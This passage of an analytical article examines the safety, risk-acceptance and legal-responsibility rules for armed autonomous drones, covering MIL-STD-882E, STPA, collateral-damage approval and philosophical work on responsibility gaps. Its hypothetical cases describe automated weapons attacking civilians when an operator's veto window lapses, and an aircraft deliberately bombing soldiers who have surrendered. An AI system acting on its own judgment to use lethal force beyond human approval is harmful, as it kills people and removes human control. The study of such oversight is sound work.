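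How much autonomy a weapon keeps can also depend on the stage of the attack. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. It could still attack a target the operator had already selected. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could do this, according to Just Security, though operators mostly piloted them until the final dive.

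The Department of Defense's 2023 version omits the sentence about lost communications. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but still requires a weapon that can't finish an attack within its limits to break off or request operator input. A jammed drone can't request input, so it has to break off when it reaches a limit. But a drone that loses its link while still within its permitted area and time hasn't reached a limit, unless the commander has made a working link one of the limits.

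How long the link has been down also matters. *Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions*, a 2026 paper, describes a drone that returns to a moving carrier. During a short interruption, software predicts where the carrier will be. If the interruption is long, the drone aborts. This works for navigation because a carrier's path is fairly predictable over a few seconds. No comparable method can predict that a civilian car will pull up beside the target, so a short interruption may be harmless for flying but still too long for an attack.

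The timers also need care, because small drones often have several layers of software, each with its own response to a lost signal. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, a 2026 study of these layers, gives the example of an autopilot that reacts after 60 seconds and a mission program that reacts after 20. Under the drone unit's 30-second veto, both could be too slow. If the link drops as the warning begins, the autopilot reacts 30 seconds after the attack starts. The mission program reacts in time only if the link drops in the first ten seconds of the warning. Requiring a live signal from the operator when the attack starts would be safer.

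### A safe state for a weapon in flight

Breaking off is useful only if there is something safe to do next, as there usually is for an unarmed patrol. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) has drones return to base when their link degrades. A care robot under ARC secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, moves to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits.

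Most of these steps work badly for an armed drone. Announcing its status may reveal its position, jamming may stop it from notifying anyone, and waiting drains its battery. If it flies home, it carries explosives over its own troops and perhaps villages. If it lands, it leaves a live warhead in a field where a child may find it. Powering down, one of Sahoo's examples of a safe state, makes a flying drone fall, and self-destruction scatters fragments over whatever is below.

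The time available also shrinks. A drone diving at 50 metres a second has four seconds until impact when it is 200 metres away. Beyond some point it can't pull up, and the only choice left is whether to hit the target or something near it.

Other weapons are more dangerous to stop than to keep running. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a 2026 paper on protection at the Large Hadron Collider, distinguishes fail-safe systems, which can stop a hazardous operation when something goes wrong, from fault-tolerant ones, which keep working. A drone searching a town should usually be fail-safe, but a warship's missile defence needs to be fault-tolerant because switching it off leaves the crew exposed.

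A law can require fail-safe behaviour, as a bill in the US Senate would, but engineers and commanders still have to decide what counts as safe at each stage of a flight. Drones that are still searching could return by a fixed route, and drones that break off an attack could fly to a quarry that scouts have found empty. During the dive, they could pull up if they have not yet passed a tested minimum distance, and otherwise continue. To find the quarry, a drone needs a way to navigate without satellites, because the enemy may be jamming their signals too. If planners can't find an acceptable place for a drone to come down along its route, they should not allow attacks there that depend on being able to break off.

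## How residual risk is estimated and who may accept it

Even if the drone unit's operators check every target and every drone has a safe place to land, about two wrong attacks still happen each month. Before an army fields such a weapon, someone has to estimate the remaining risk and sign to accept it.

American programmes estimate and accept residual risk under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which applies the same method to trucks, radars and missiles. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further safeguards, so it rules out no level of risk in advance. A worse rating mainly means that someone more senior has to accept the risk.

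### Severity, probability and the matrix

Engineers record each hazard in a tracking system and look for a way to remove it. If they can't, they change the design, add devices that interrupt an accident, or add warnings. Procedures and training come last, and programmes should avoid relying on them alone when a hazard could kill. A unit whose main safeguard is an operator watching video is therefore relying mainly on the lowest-ranked kind of measure. A chip that stops a drone after four attacks ranks higher because it is an engineered feature, and it works even when the crew is tired.

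Engineers then rate each hazard by the worst harm it could do. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone, cause permanent total disability, do irreversible and significant environmental damage, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could cause at least one lost working day or $100,000 in losses, and anything less severe is negligible.

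Combining severity with probability gives the risk level. The numerical bands below come from an example in the standard's appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 10 or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
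| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (under 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist, and training or warnings cannot move a hazard there. Programmes may use other bands or another matrix if their service formally approves it. These alternatives can be stricter than the standard. For example, one U.S. Air Force test complex treats software risks as high when they would be serious under the standard.

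### The drone unit in the matrix

A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle can kill the driver, so the severity is rated catastrophic. The rating would be the same for a bus with 40 people on board, because catastrophic is the highest level on the scale.

The unit's software is wrong in 2% of its proposals, which puts the hazard in the "probable" row and makes the risk high. Operator review prevents about three-quarters of the wrong attacks, which lowers the rate to about 0.5% of attacks and moves the hazard down to "occasional". The risk is still high, so the same official has to sign for it.

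To lower its risk to "serious", the unit would need fewer than one wrong attack in 1,000. With the same software, its operators would have to catch about 95% of the wrong proposals instead of 75%. A "medium" rating requires a rate below one in a million. At 400 attacks a month, the unit would take more than 200 years to make a million attacks, and testers would need about three million trials without a wrong attack to show such a rate.

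Bands this wide prevent a programme from avoiding senior scrutiny of a lethal hazard through a modest improvement and an optimistic estimate. But they also hide differences that a commander would want to know about. Cutting the rate from 0.9% to 0.11% would prevent nearly nine in ten wrong attacks without changing the cell, while a further cut to 0.09% would prevent very few more but move the decision to a less senior official. The person who signs should see the estimated number of wrong attacks as well as the colour of the cell.

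### Counting per attack, per hour or per lifetime

The result also depends on how the engineers measure exposure. A probability in the standard's appendix is the number of mishaps divided by a measure of exposure, such as the life of one item, missile firings, flight hours or years of service. Suppose the unit's drones fly 3,000 hours a month in total and the army keeps the software for two years. The table gives the expected number of wrong attacks for each unit of exposure, treating the 400 proposals as roughly 400 attacks.

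| Exposure | Software alone, 2% wrong | After operator review, 0.5% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Two years of service | 192 (frequent, high) | 48 (frequent, high) |
| One month | 8 (frequent, high) | 2 (frequent, high) |
| One attack | 0.02 (probable, high) | 0.005 (occasional, high) |
| One flight hour | 0.0027 (occasional, high) | 0.00067 (remote, serious) |
| One flight minute | 0.000044 (remote, serious) | 0.000011 (remote, serious) |

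The drones are the same in all of these rows. A programme manager who wanted to avoid needing the most senior official's acceptance could count wrong attacks per flight hour, which is a normal measure for aircraft. Counting them over the two years would make that official's acceptance more likely to be needed. To fall outside the high-risk cells, the unit would need fewer than one wrong attack in about 9.6 million.

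Lifetime risk also depends on how many attacks a weapon makes. A drone that explodes on impact makes only one attack, so its lifetime risk is the same as its risk per attack. A reusable drone that makes 200 attacks at the 0.5% rate has about a 63% chance of making at least one wrong attack.

The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions, which at least lets a reviewer see the choice. For the drone unit, the rate per attack is useful for comparing software versions, but it doesn't reflect the number of attacks. At the same error rate, ten times as many attacks would produce ten times as many wrong ones, yet the hazard would stay in the same cell. The monthly total is closer to what matters to people living near the front, so a sensible file would include both figures.

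### When software gains control

Software poses a more basic problem for the method. The Department of Defense acknowledges in the standard that the failure probability of a single software function is "difficult at best" to estimate and can't be determined from historical data. Engineers therefore also classify each software function by how much control it has over dangerous hardware. The more control it has and the worse the possible harm, the more analysis they must do.

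| Control category | What the software does | Required analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware with no chance for anyone to detect an error and step in safely | Requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act, or displays a danger that an operator must act on at once | The same |
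| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent backups | Requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but nobody has to act to prevent a mishap | Requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | None |

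The safety standard and Directive 3000.09 define "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently. A drone that attacks unless an operator vetoes it is autonomous under the directive, but its software is probably semi-autonomous under the standard, because the operator has time to intervene. If she has 30 seconds to veto an attack and that turns out to be too short to notice a mistake, the software is autonomous under the standard too.

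When the operator approves each attack, the software fits category 3 only if the operator also has redundant sources of information. An operator who sees only the drone's own video and the software's label doesn't have them. The unit would need to add a source, such as a second sensor or a separate recognition program, to justify the lower category.

Moving from approval to a veto would therefore add an analysis of the code, assuming the unit was rated category 3 to begin with. Moving from the veto to authorising an area would add nothing, because the top two categories require the same work for a lethal hazard. That seems wrong for a step that removes the last check on individual targets. The code analysis may not help much. If a program has learned to recognise vehicles from labelled images, engineers can read every line without finding out why it confuses tractors with tanks, because the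 confusion is in the learned numbers. The standard counts data as part of software, but it dates from 2012, before most weapons programmes used such methods.

If a programme skips the required analysis, it must record the gap as a risk. That risk is high for the top two categories when the hazard is lethal. The programme manager then either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal request for someone to accept the risk.

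An optional appendix offers another way to rate a software defect, by counting the independent barriers that remain. A defect that can lead directly to a death is a high risk. If one independent interlock or human action remains to prevent the death, the risk is serious, and if two remain, it is medium. By this method, the drone unit's risk would be serious under either approval or veto, because one person can prevent the death in both cases. But she will probably catch far fewer mistakes under a veto, and the rating doesn't reflect that difference.

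### Who signs, and what the user can say

The rules for acceptance are in a separate instruction, the Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020). It sets three levels of authority.

| Risk | Who may accept it | The user's role |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, the top acquisition official of a service | Must formally agree beforehand |
| Serious | Program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes | Must formally agree beforehand |
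| Medium or low | Program manager | Takes part in the process, but formal agreement is not required |

The army's top acquisition official would have to accept the risk for the drone unit, with the agreement of a representative of equivalent rank from the forces that will use the drones. Those forces could therefore veto the decision, at least on paper.

Residual risk has to be estimated and accepted before the programme exposes people, equipment or the environment to the hazard, so the army may need one acceptance for a field test and another for combat use. If mishap reports later show that the risk is higher than estimated, someone has to accept it again at the new level. Whoever signs accepts the risk on behalf of the service, but whether that person is also legally responsible for any harm is a separate question.

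Users have good reason to object to a drone that might attack their own side, but less reason to object to a fast, effective one that sometimes hits civilians. The standard tells engineers to consider hazards to the public, but no representative of the public has to agree before the risk is accepted.

A single acceptance of residual risk, like the senior review, can cover several oversight steps, and the commander can then move between them without another signature. The file should therefore include a risk estimate for each step, and the official who signs should assume that the unit will use the riskiest step.

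### Whether the acquisition reforms moved the authority

In November 2025 the Pentagon, which had taken the name Department of War two months earlier, published its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, a plan to rebuild its buying process. The plan replaces program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who have more power over money, requirements and staff. The Air Force gave all its program executive officers the new title on 4 July 2026, according to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)*.

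The authority to accept risk does not appear to have moved to a different level. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition school, lists a change to the general acquisition instruction on 8 April 2026 but, as of June, no revision since 2020 of the engineering instruction that names the acceptance authorities. In the Air Force, the same people presumably still accept serious risks under their new title. A new portfolio manager for unmanned systems could complicate the chain of risk acceptance for drones.

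The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020), an earlier version of the general instruction, has the program manager decide, in consultation with the user's representative, which safety risks the programme can accept. This is consistent with the engineering instruction only if the manager sorts the risks and refers the larger ones to a higher authority, although the 2020 text read alone might suggest that managers can accept any risk.

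The safety standard uses JCIDS, a process for setting military requirements, to identify the user's representative for fielding decisions. The Pentagon replaced JCIDS in January 2026, so the standard's definition is out of date, though a service can surely still name someone.

The reforms probably matter more for the people who advise the signer. The Department of War wants the specialists who certify designs to work under the portfolio executives and be accountable to them. It says that too many certifiers with too little expertise have caused delays and cost overruns, and that the new balance will still produce safe systems. The complaint about certifiers may well be fair. But an engineer who has to report that a drone's risk is high would be less independent of the portfolio executive, who is responsible for delivering the drone quickly and won't want to hear that.

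The strategy also includes plans to reward managers who take risks that turn out well. Much of this seems to refer to cost and schedule risk. For a safety hazard, though, a good outcome is a poor test of the decision. At a 0.5% error rate, 199 attacks in 200 go as planned, so a manager who accepted the risk carelessly will usually look as good as one who checked it.

### Where a standard for accidents runs out

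MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, with a small exception for environmental harm. A drone that falls on a village after its engine fails fits this definition. A drone that works perfectly but destroys a tractor and kills the farmer is harder to classify, because the operator intended the attack and the weapon hit what it aimed at. Nobody intended to kill a farmer, though, so engineers can reasonably call it a mishap, and should. Yet if the mistake came from an old entry in an intelligence database, the drone's hazard file may omit that cause because the database belongs to another programme.

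A commander may also foresee deaths, as when a unit attacks a real tank and expects to kill someone in the house beside it. The law of war then requires the attack to be proportionate, and a score for accidental deaths doesn't measure that.

The 2023 change to the standard partly addressed these cases. Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change came out of the Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm. Under that plan, safety reviews were to cover features such as aborting a weapon after launch or adjusting the size of its explosion. The revised text defines civilian harm as civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects resulting from military operations, and does not require the harm to be unintentional. It also includes civilian-harm requirements among the examples of requirements that programmes should identify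 and write into specifications, which gives designers a clearer reason to build in an abort command. Hales lists no change to the matrix or to the definition of a mishap, so the official who signs still sees a score designed for accidents.

The probability estimate is the other weak point, because software doesn't wear out and break at measurable rates as metal parts do. A recognition program will normally make the same mistake every time it is shown the same image, so the "2%" describes how often the drones meet images that fool it. A new decoy or a change of season can therefore raise a weapon's risk from serious back to high before anyone knows that the risk must be accepted again.

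Pentagon officials know that the standard needs revision. In *MIL-STD-882E*, slides for an industry conference (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), a technical group reports 62 gaps in it. The proposed remedy was a new edition, MIL-STD-882F, prepared in increments and followed by another edition.

### Tracing unsafe decisions with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) avoids the probability problem because it does not require a probability estimate. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it because many accidents happen when every part works as designed. In the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, for example, the launchers carried out an officer's order.

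The analysis has four steps. For the drone unit they might go like this.

1. Define the losses to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. The loss is the death of a civilian, and the dangerous condition is a drone committed to attacking something that is not a lawful target.
2. Draw who controls what. The commander authorises areas, the operator approves or vetoes attacks, and the software steers the drone. Each of them relies on feedback, such as video, labels and position reports.
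3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing when someone needs it, present when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out why each of these might happen, and write a requirement that prevents it.

In the third step, the analyst might find that an operator could fail to veto an attack on an ambulance because she is watching her other drone, or that a slow link could deliver her veto after the drone can no longer pull up. A commander's 30-minute authorisation might also still be running when families start to cross the square. All of these can happen without a component failing. From the last case, the analyst might derive a requirement that anyone watching the area can cancel the authorisation, and that the drones need a recent confirmation before each attack.

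Leveson reports that analysts who used the method on the US ballistic missile defence system in the mid-2000s found so many ways an inadvertent launch could happen that fixing them delayed deployment and testing by six months. A variant called STPA-Sec applies the same analysis to deliberate interference, such as an enemy jamming links or building decoys.

STPA can't replace the estimate. An official who receives a list of 80 unsafe scenarios still wants to know which ones happen every month. The list also leaves out any scenario its writers didn't think of. The two approaches combine fairly naturally. STPA identifies the scenarios, including those that cross from one programme to another, and the unit then measures what it can by staging mistakes in exercises. Where the unit can't measure a risk, the file should record that instead of giving a probability.

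### Sending strikes with more expected harm to higher commanders

Armed forces use another method to match risk to rank for individual strikes. US targeting staff estimate collateral damage in five levels, using a method issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2009. They check for civilians and protected buildings within reach of the weapon's effects. If they find any, they look for a smaller warhead, a different fuse or a better angle of attack. At the fifth level, they can no longer expect to avoid civilian casualties and must estimate the number. The rules for each campaign then determine how senior the approving commander must be.

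During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed approval from Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary. *The New York Times* reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all had been approved. It is fair to question what the requirement achieved, but it might have prevented some strikes that would not appear in the count, since staff who dreaded sending a request to Washington could choose a smaller bomb or abandon the target.

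The system covers harm that commanders foresee and accept, which the safety matrix leaves out. But it takes the staff's identification of the target as given. If the drone unit's software labels a lone tractor in an empty field as a tank, the estimate of civilian deaths is zero, and the strike can go ahead at the lowest level of approval.

Adding the chance of a mistake to each estimate wouldn't fix this. At a 0.5% error rate, with one person in each wrongly attacked vehicle, the expected toll is 0.005 deaths per attack, which is below any sensible threshold for a single strike. But the unit makes 200 attacks in about two weeks, and over that many the toll adds up to one expected death. It would work better for the unit to keep a running total of expected deaths from mistakes and need a higher commander's approval each time the total reached one. With no operator review and a 2% error rate,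 it would need approval after every 50 attacks. The commander could approve a batch of attacks in advance, so nobody would need to reach a general during a 30-second warning.

### The British rules for AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a rule specifically for AI in November 2024. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, applies across the armed forces, including to software that has nothing to do with weapons. Each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer to oversee how it follows the rules. Project teams assess both ethical and safety risks, and the more serious the risk, the more senior the person who must approve it, up to ministers.

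JSP 936 covers a wider range of problems than the American safety standard. A targeting program could have a low error rate even though nobody can explain why it chose a particular house. Under JSP 936, someone has to own that risk. But such a risk has no error rate to put in a band, so its rating depends heavily on judgment, and the project team makes the first judgment. If the team rates the risk too low, it may never trigger the escalation.

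British safety law adds a stricter requirement that risks be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The American standard calls for reducing risk to the lowest acceptable level within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. If a second sensor would halve the drone unit's wrong attacks at modest cost, a British official would find it hard to refuse, while an American official could more easily accept the risk and keep to the schedule. Any such test is harder to apply in combat, because a delay can also lead to deaths.

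### A threshold agreed by many parties

In all of these systems the armed forces, or the government that commands them, decide how much risk is tolerable. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an international forum with military, civilian and humanitarian members should decide instead. The forum would classify a weapon in a particular use as broadly acceptable, acceptable under conditions, or unacceptable. The consequences could range from a voluntary code to a ban.

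The estimate of residual risk starts from a framework used by climate scientists, which separates the hazard from who is exposed to it, how vulnerable those people are, and what protections exist. This improves on a single probability because it accounts separately for differences in exposure and vulnerability. For example, the same drone is more dangerous over a village where people can't afford to leave than over a village that has emptied.

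In the sample matrix from Blanchard and colleagues, the risk rating depends heavily on where the bands are drawn. The matrix has five levels of severity and five equal bands of likelihood, the lowest running from 0 to 20%. Counted per attack, the drone unit's 0.5% chance of a wrong attack falls in that lowest band, so the risk is "low" even at the worst severity, though it is high under the US standard. Counted per month, the chance of at least one wrong attack is about 87%, and the risk becomes "extreme". Blanchard and colleagues offer the matrix as a starting point and acknowledge that critics have found serious faults in such tables.

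The proposal's treatment of weak evidence is more useful. If experts rate an event as unlikely but know little about it, the forum could treat it like a more likely event that they understand well. For example, if all the drone unit's tests came from ten farms, its risk might move up a band, from "low" to "high", until someone tested it more widely. This would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, and officials could adopt the rule without waiting for a treaty.

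To decide what is tolerable, the forum would weigh legal and moral principles against military interests. Blanchard and colleagues borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

*W* = (*I* × *w*₁) / (*C* × *w*₂)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, and *C* is how much the competing interest, such as national security, matters in this case. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the importance the community gives to each in general. A high result favours protecting the principle. With equal weights, a drone that searches near villages might score 4 for interference and 2 for military importance. The result is 2, which supports strict limits. If the drone searched an empty steppe instead, the interference might be 1 and the result 0.5, which supports tolerance.

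The numbers are invented. Blanchard and colleagues deliberately assign none of their own, because any values would look arbitrary without some international agreement. That is honest, but it leaves open the hard question of which weights to use. Two states that disagree about a weapon can choose weights that match their views and get opposite answers from the same formula.

The formula is also in tension with the law of war, which allows this kind of weighing only when the target itself is lawful. A forum could use the formula to decide which weapons states may field and where, but not to excuse a strike on a vehicle that the operator knew was a tractor.

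The forum would also need members whose agreement matters. Blanchard and colleagues see defining a global community as one of the main obstacles. States that build these drones would want a say in proportion to their power, and few would let outsiders inspect their error rates. Somebody would also have to decide who represents the farmers under the flight path, who have the most at stake.

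## Who answers for harm when control is shared

The official who accepts the drone unit's residual risk agrees in advance that some attacks will be wrong. That signature doesn't decide who is to blame when one of them kills a farmer, or who has to explain the death to his family. People often merge four separate things:

- Accepting a risk: someone with the authority to do so decides beforehand to go ahead despite a stated danger.
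- Causing harm: someone's act or failure to act contributes to the death.
- Legal liability: a court, or another state, can hold a person, company or state to account under a particular rule.
- Owing an answer: someone has to explain the death to the family or compensate them, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

One kind of responsibility can apply without the others. An engineer may help cause a death without having accepted any risk, and a state may owe a family money even though no court could convict anyone.

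### One wrong attack, from design to impact

Suppose the unit is using the veto arrangement. A farmer is driving a tractor with its front loader raised, and the software labels the tractor as a listed armoured vehicle. The operator is looking at her other drone. The 30-second warning runs out, and the drone attacks and kills the farmer. The area, the time and the number of attacks are all within the approved limits.

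| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Few training images showed tractors with raised loaders | Add such images, or make the software hold back when unsure |
| Tester | All the trials took place over the same ten farms | Ask for more trials, or state the gap in the report |
| Approving official | The file predicted two wrong attacks a month, using a catch rate from operators who had time to check | Demand a new measurement, narrow the approval or refuse it |
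| Commander | It was harvest time and farmers were out working | Keep approval for each attack, or give each operator one drone |
| Operator | She had a label and 30 seconds of video, which she missed | Veto the attack |
| State | Its employees had recorded all of this, in separate files | Pay for tests and staff, change the rules, compensate the family |

All six contributed to the death, but only the official formally accepted the risk. The designer and the tester knew most about how the software fails but nothing about this field. The operator could have seen the field, but she didn't know that a raised loader might fool the software.

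Lena Trabucco, an international lawyer, describes a similar case for the Modern War Institute. A Reaper drone requests permission to hit a vehicle that will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone attacks while the operator is still deliberating and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because developers had already set the limits of the drone's behaviour and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. Somebody must also have decided that the drone could attack without a reply, and that decision probably mattered more than anything the operator did in those 15 seconds.

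### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone in such a chain can fairly be blamed. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the user through the manual, so the user is responsible for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the maker is responsible for defects.

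Matthias argues that machines which learn while operating break this arrangement. In his example, a Mars vehicle films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses those records to choose its route. It then drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle relied on what it had learned on Mars. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible.

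The drone unit's software fits this example only partly. If it learns before launch and doesn't change in flight, testers can examine the same program that will fly. They can estimate how often it will attack a tractor, though they can't predict which one. Several people control that error rate and can answer for it, even though nobody controls the individual error.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow used the gap to argue against deploying such weapons at all. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The argument has five steps:

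1. A just war requires that someone can answer for each death. The relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened.
2. Programmers can't answer for it if they disclosed the weapon's limits, or if it makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. A commander who sends the weapon accepts a risk, like an officer whose artillery shells may land off target. But the more the weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame him.
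4. The machine can't answer either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Using the weapon is therefore unfair to its victims or to the officer who takes the blame.

Sparrow concedes that existing weapons are still comparable to artillery. The drone unit's weapons surely are too, since the software has no reasons of its own for hitting a tractor. By this argument, the unit's commander can still answer for them. In Sparrow's other example, which is closer to current practice, a fighter pilot destroys an aircraft because an AI system has marked it as hostile on his display. If the mark was wrong, it isn't obvious that the pilot is responsible, even though he made the final decision.

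Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that a partly autonomous agent can sometimes kill without anyone being fully responsible, as when children commit a murder that their parents couldn't have foreseen. But they deny that a weapon's partial autonomy excuses the people who deploy it. Sparrow had compared robots to child soldiers, who act for themselves but can't bear full moral responsibility. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is plainly responsible for the killings they carried out. Giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it is at least negligent.

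They also explain how responsibility works for engineered systems that sometimes fail. A public authority sets a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability that a bridge or a drug must reach. Engineers have to meet it, and users have to stay within the stated conditions. If a lorry driver takes seven tons over a bridge with a five-ton limit and it collapses, the driver is to blame. If a flood expected once in 300 years destroys a sound bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame.

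The risk level set for a weapon might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. If the regulator, the engineers and the commander all did their jobs, Simpson and Müller think nobody may be to blame for the non-combatant's death. But somebody can still owe compensation, as a drug company might for a rare side effect of a drug it was right to sell.

This is a good answer to Sparrow because it separates blame from what the victim's family deserves. It is harder to apply to the drone unit. Directive 3000.09 sets no figure that could serve as the tolerance level, and a government at war is much less neutral than a bridge inspector. A single death can't show whether a weapon has met its level, so the unit has to find and count its wrong attacks.

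### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, blame sometimes falls on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the system's human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame as the nearest person, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water. A relief valve then jammed open, and someone had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier. The operators misread the situation and shut off the emergency pumps. That made the accident much worse, but their instruments didn't directly show the level of cooling water, and managers had ignored earlier blockages. Within two weeks, the *Los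 Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber.

In the last 30 seconds of the farmer's life, the operator was looking at the wrong screen and failed to veto the attack. An investigator who studied only those 30 seconds would miss that the commander had given her two drones to watch, and that the official had counted on a catch rate that nobody had measured under a veto. Even when the unit's operators had time to check every proposal, their share of the outcome was only about 6% by the entropy measure. Her inattention still matters, and much more of the blame would be hers if she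 had been playing a game on her phone.

### What a criminal court would have to prove

To convict someone of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to show that the person acted wilfully, meaning with intent or, for some crimes, recklessly. In *War torts*, Crootof (2016) expects autonomous weapons to commit serious violations that no person intended or recklessly caused, and argues that nobody can or should be criminally liable for them. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) likewise notes that contributing to an unlawful attack isn't enough without intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to prove when the machine behaved unpredictably.

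In the farmer's case, the designer, the tester and the operator were at most careless. The commander's case is harder because he knew that some attacks would be wrong, though an officer who orders artillery fire knows that too. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustifiable risk, and courts have little guidance on what error rate would make a weapon's use unjustifiable. If the drones had hit three tractors the week before and he had changed nothing, the case against him would be much stronger.

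Superiors can also be convicted under command responsibility, which makes them liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The modern doctrine goes back to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, and Articles 86 and 87 of the First Additional Protocol set out commanders' duties. "Should have known" is easier to prove than intent, especially if the drones record everything. But a subordinate must have committed a crime, and Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that the doctrine could never apply to fully autonomous weapons because a machine can't have the mental state that a crime requires.

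That seems right about the machine but too broad about the people around it. If operators deliberately let drones attack tractors, their commander could be liable for failing to stop them. He could also be directly liable for his own orders.

A legal analysis on Rethinking SLIC points out that civil claims against a manufacturer don't require the same proof of intent. A family might only have to show that the designer was negligent. But in the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects military contractors from many claims over faulty designs. That protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A designer who reports the problem with raised loaders is therefore much safer from a lawsuit, while the official who approved the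 drone anyway has more to justify.

### When a state is responsible

A state is usually easier to hold responsible than a person. *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* (Zigane, 2026) applies the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. Under these articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A claimant doesn't have to prove that an official intended the harm unless the obligation requires it.

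The drone unit belongs to an army, so its attacks count as the state's own. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates the duty of distinction, so the attack on the tractor may not have been a breach. The case for a breach is stronger if the army neglected a feasible precaution, such as keeping the drones away from fields during the harvest.

Attribution is harder when a state supports an armed group that uses autonomous weapons. The International Court of Justice asks whether the state had effective control of the operation in which the violation occurred. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked only whether the state had overall control of the group. Zigane prefers the looser test, because opaque software makes it harder to prove that a state directed a particular violation. But the International Court of Justice rejected that test for state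 responsibility in 2007.

A state that helps another commit an unlawful act can also be responsible, but only if it knows the circumstances that make the act unlawful, gives the help in order to facilitate the act, and is itself bound by the obligation that the act breaches. Zigane thinks US military aid to Israel appears to meet these conditions. The argument is weakest on the second condition, because intending to support Israel's military operations isn't the same as intending to support unlawful ones.

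Because the basic rules of humanitarian law protect the interests of all states, any state may invoke them against a state that breaks them. It may also take lawful measures, such as suspending arms exports, though Zigane notes that states have been reluctant to do so. The farmer's family has no claim of its own under these articles. If no state takes up the case, the legal responsibility may make no practical difference to the family.

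### Responsibility fixed before launch

One way to make responsibility clearer is to write it down before the weapon is deployed. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would sign one after working through the mission with lawyers, engineers and other experts. Simulations would slow down fast weapons and speed up slow ones so that the commander could examine the weapons' decisions at a human pace.

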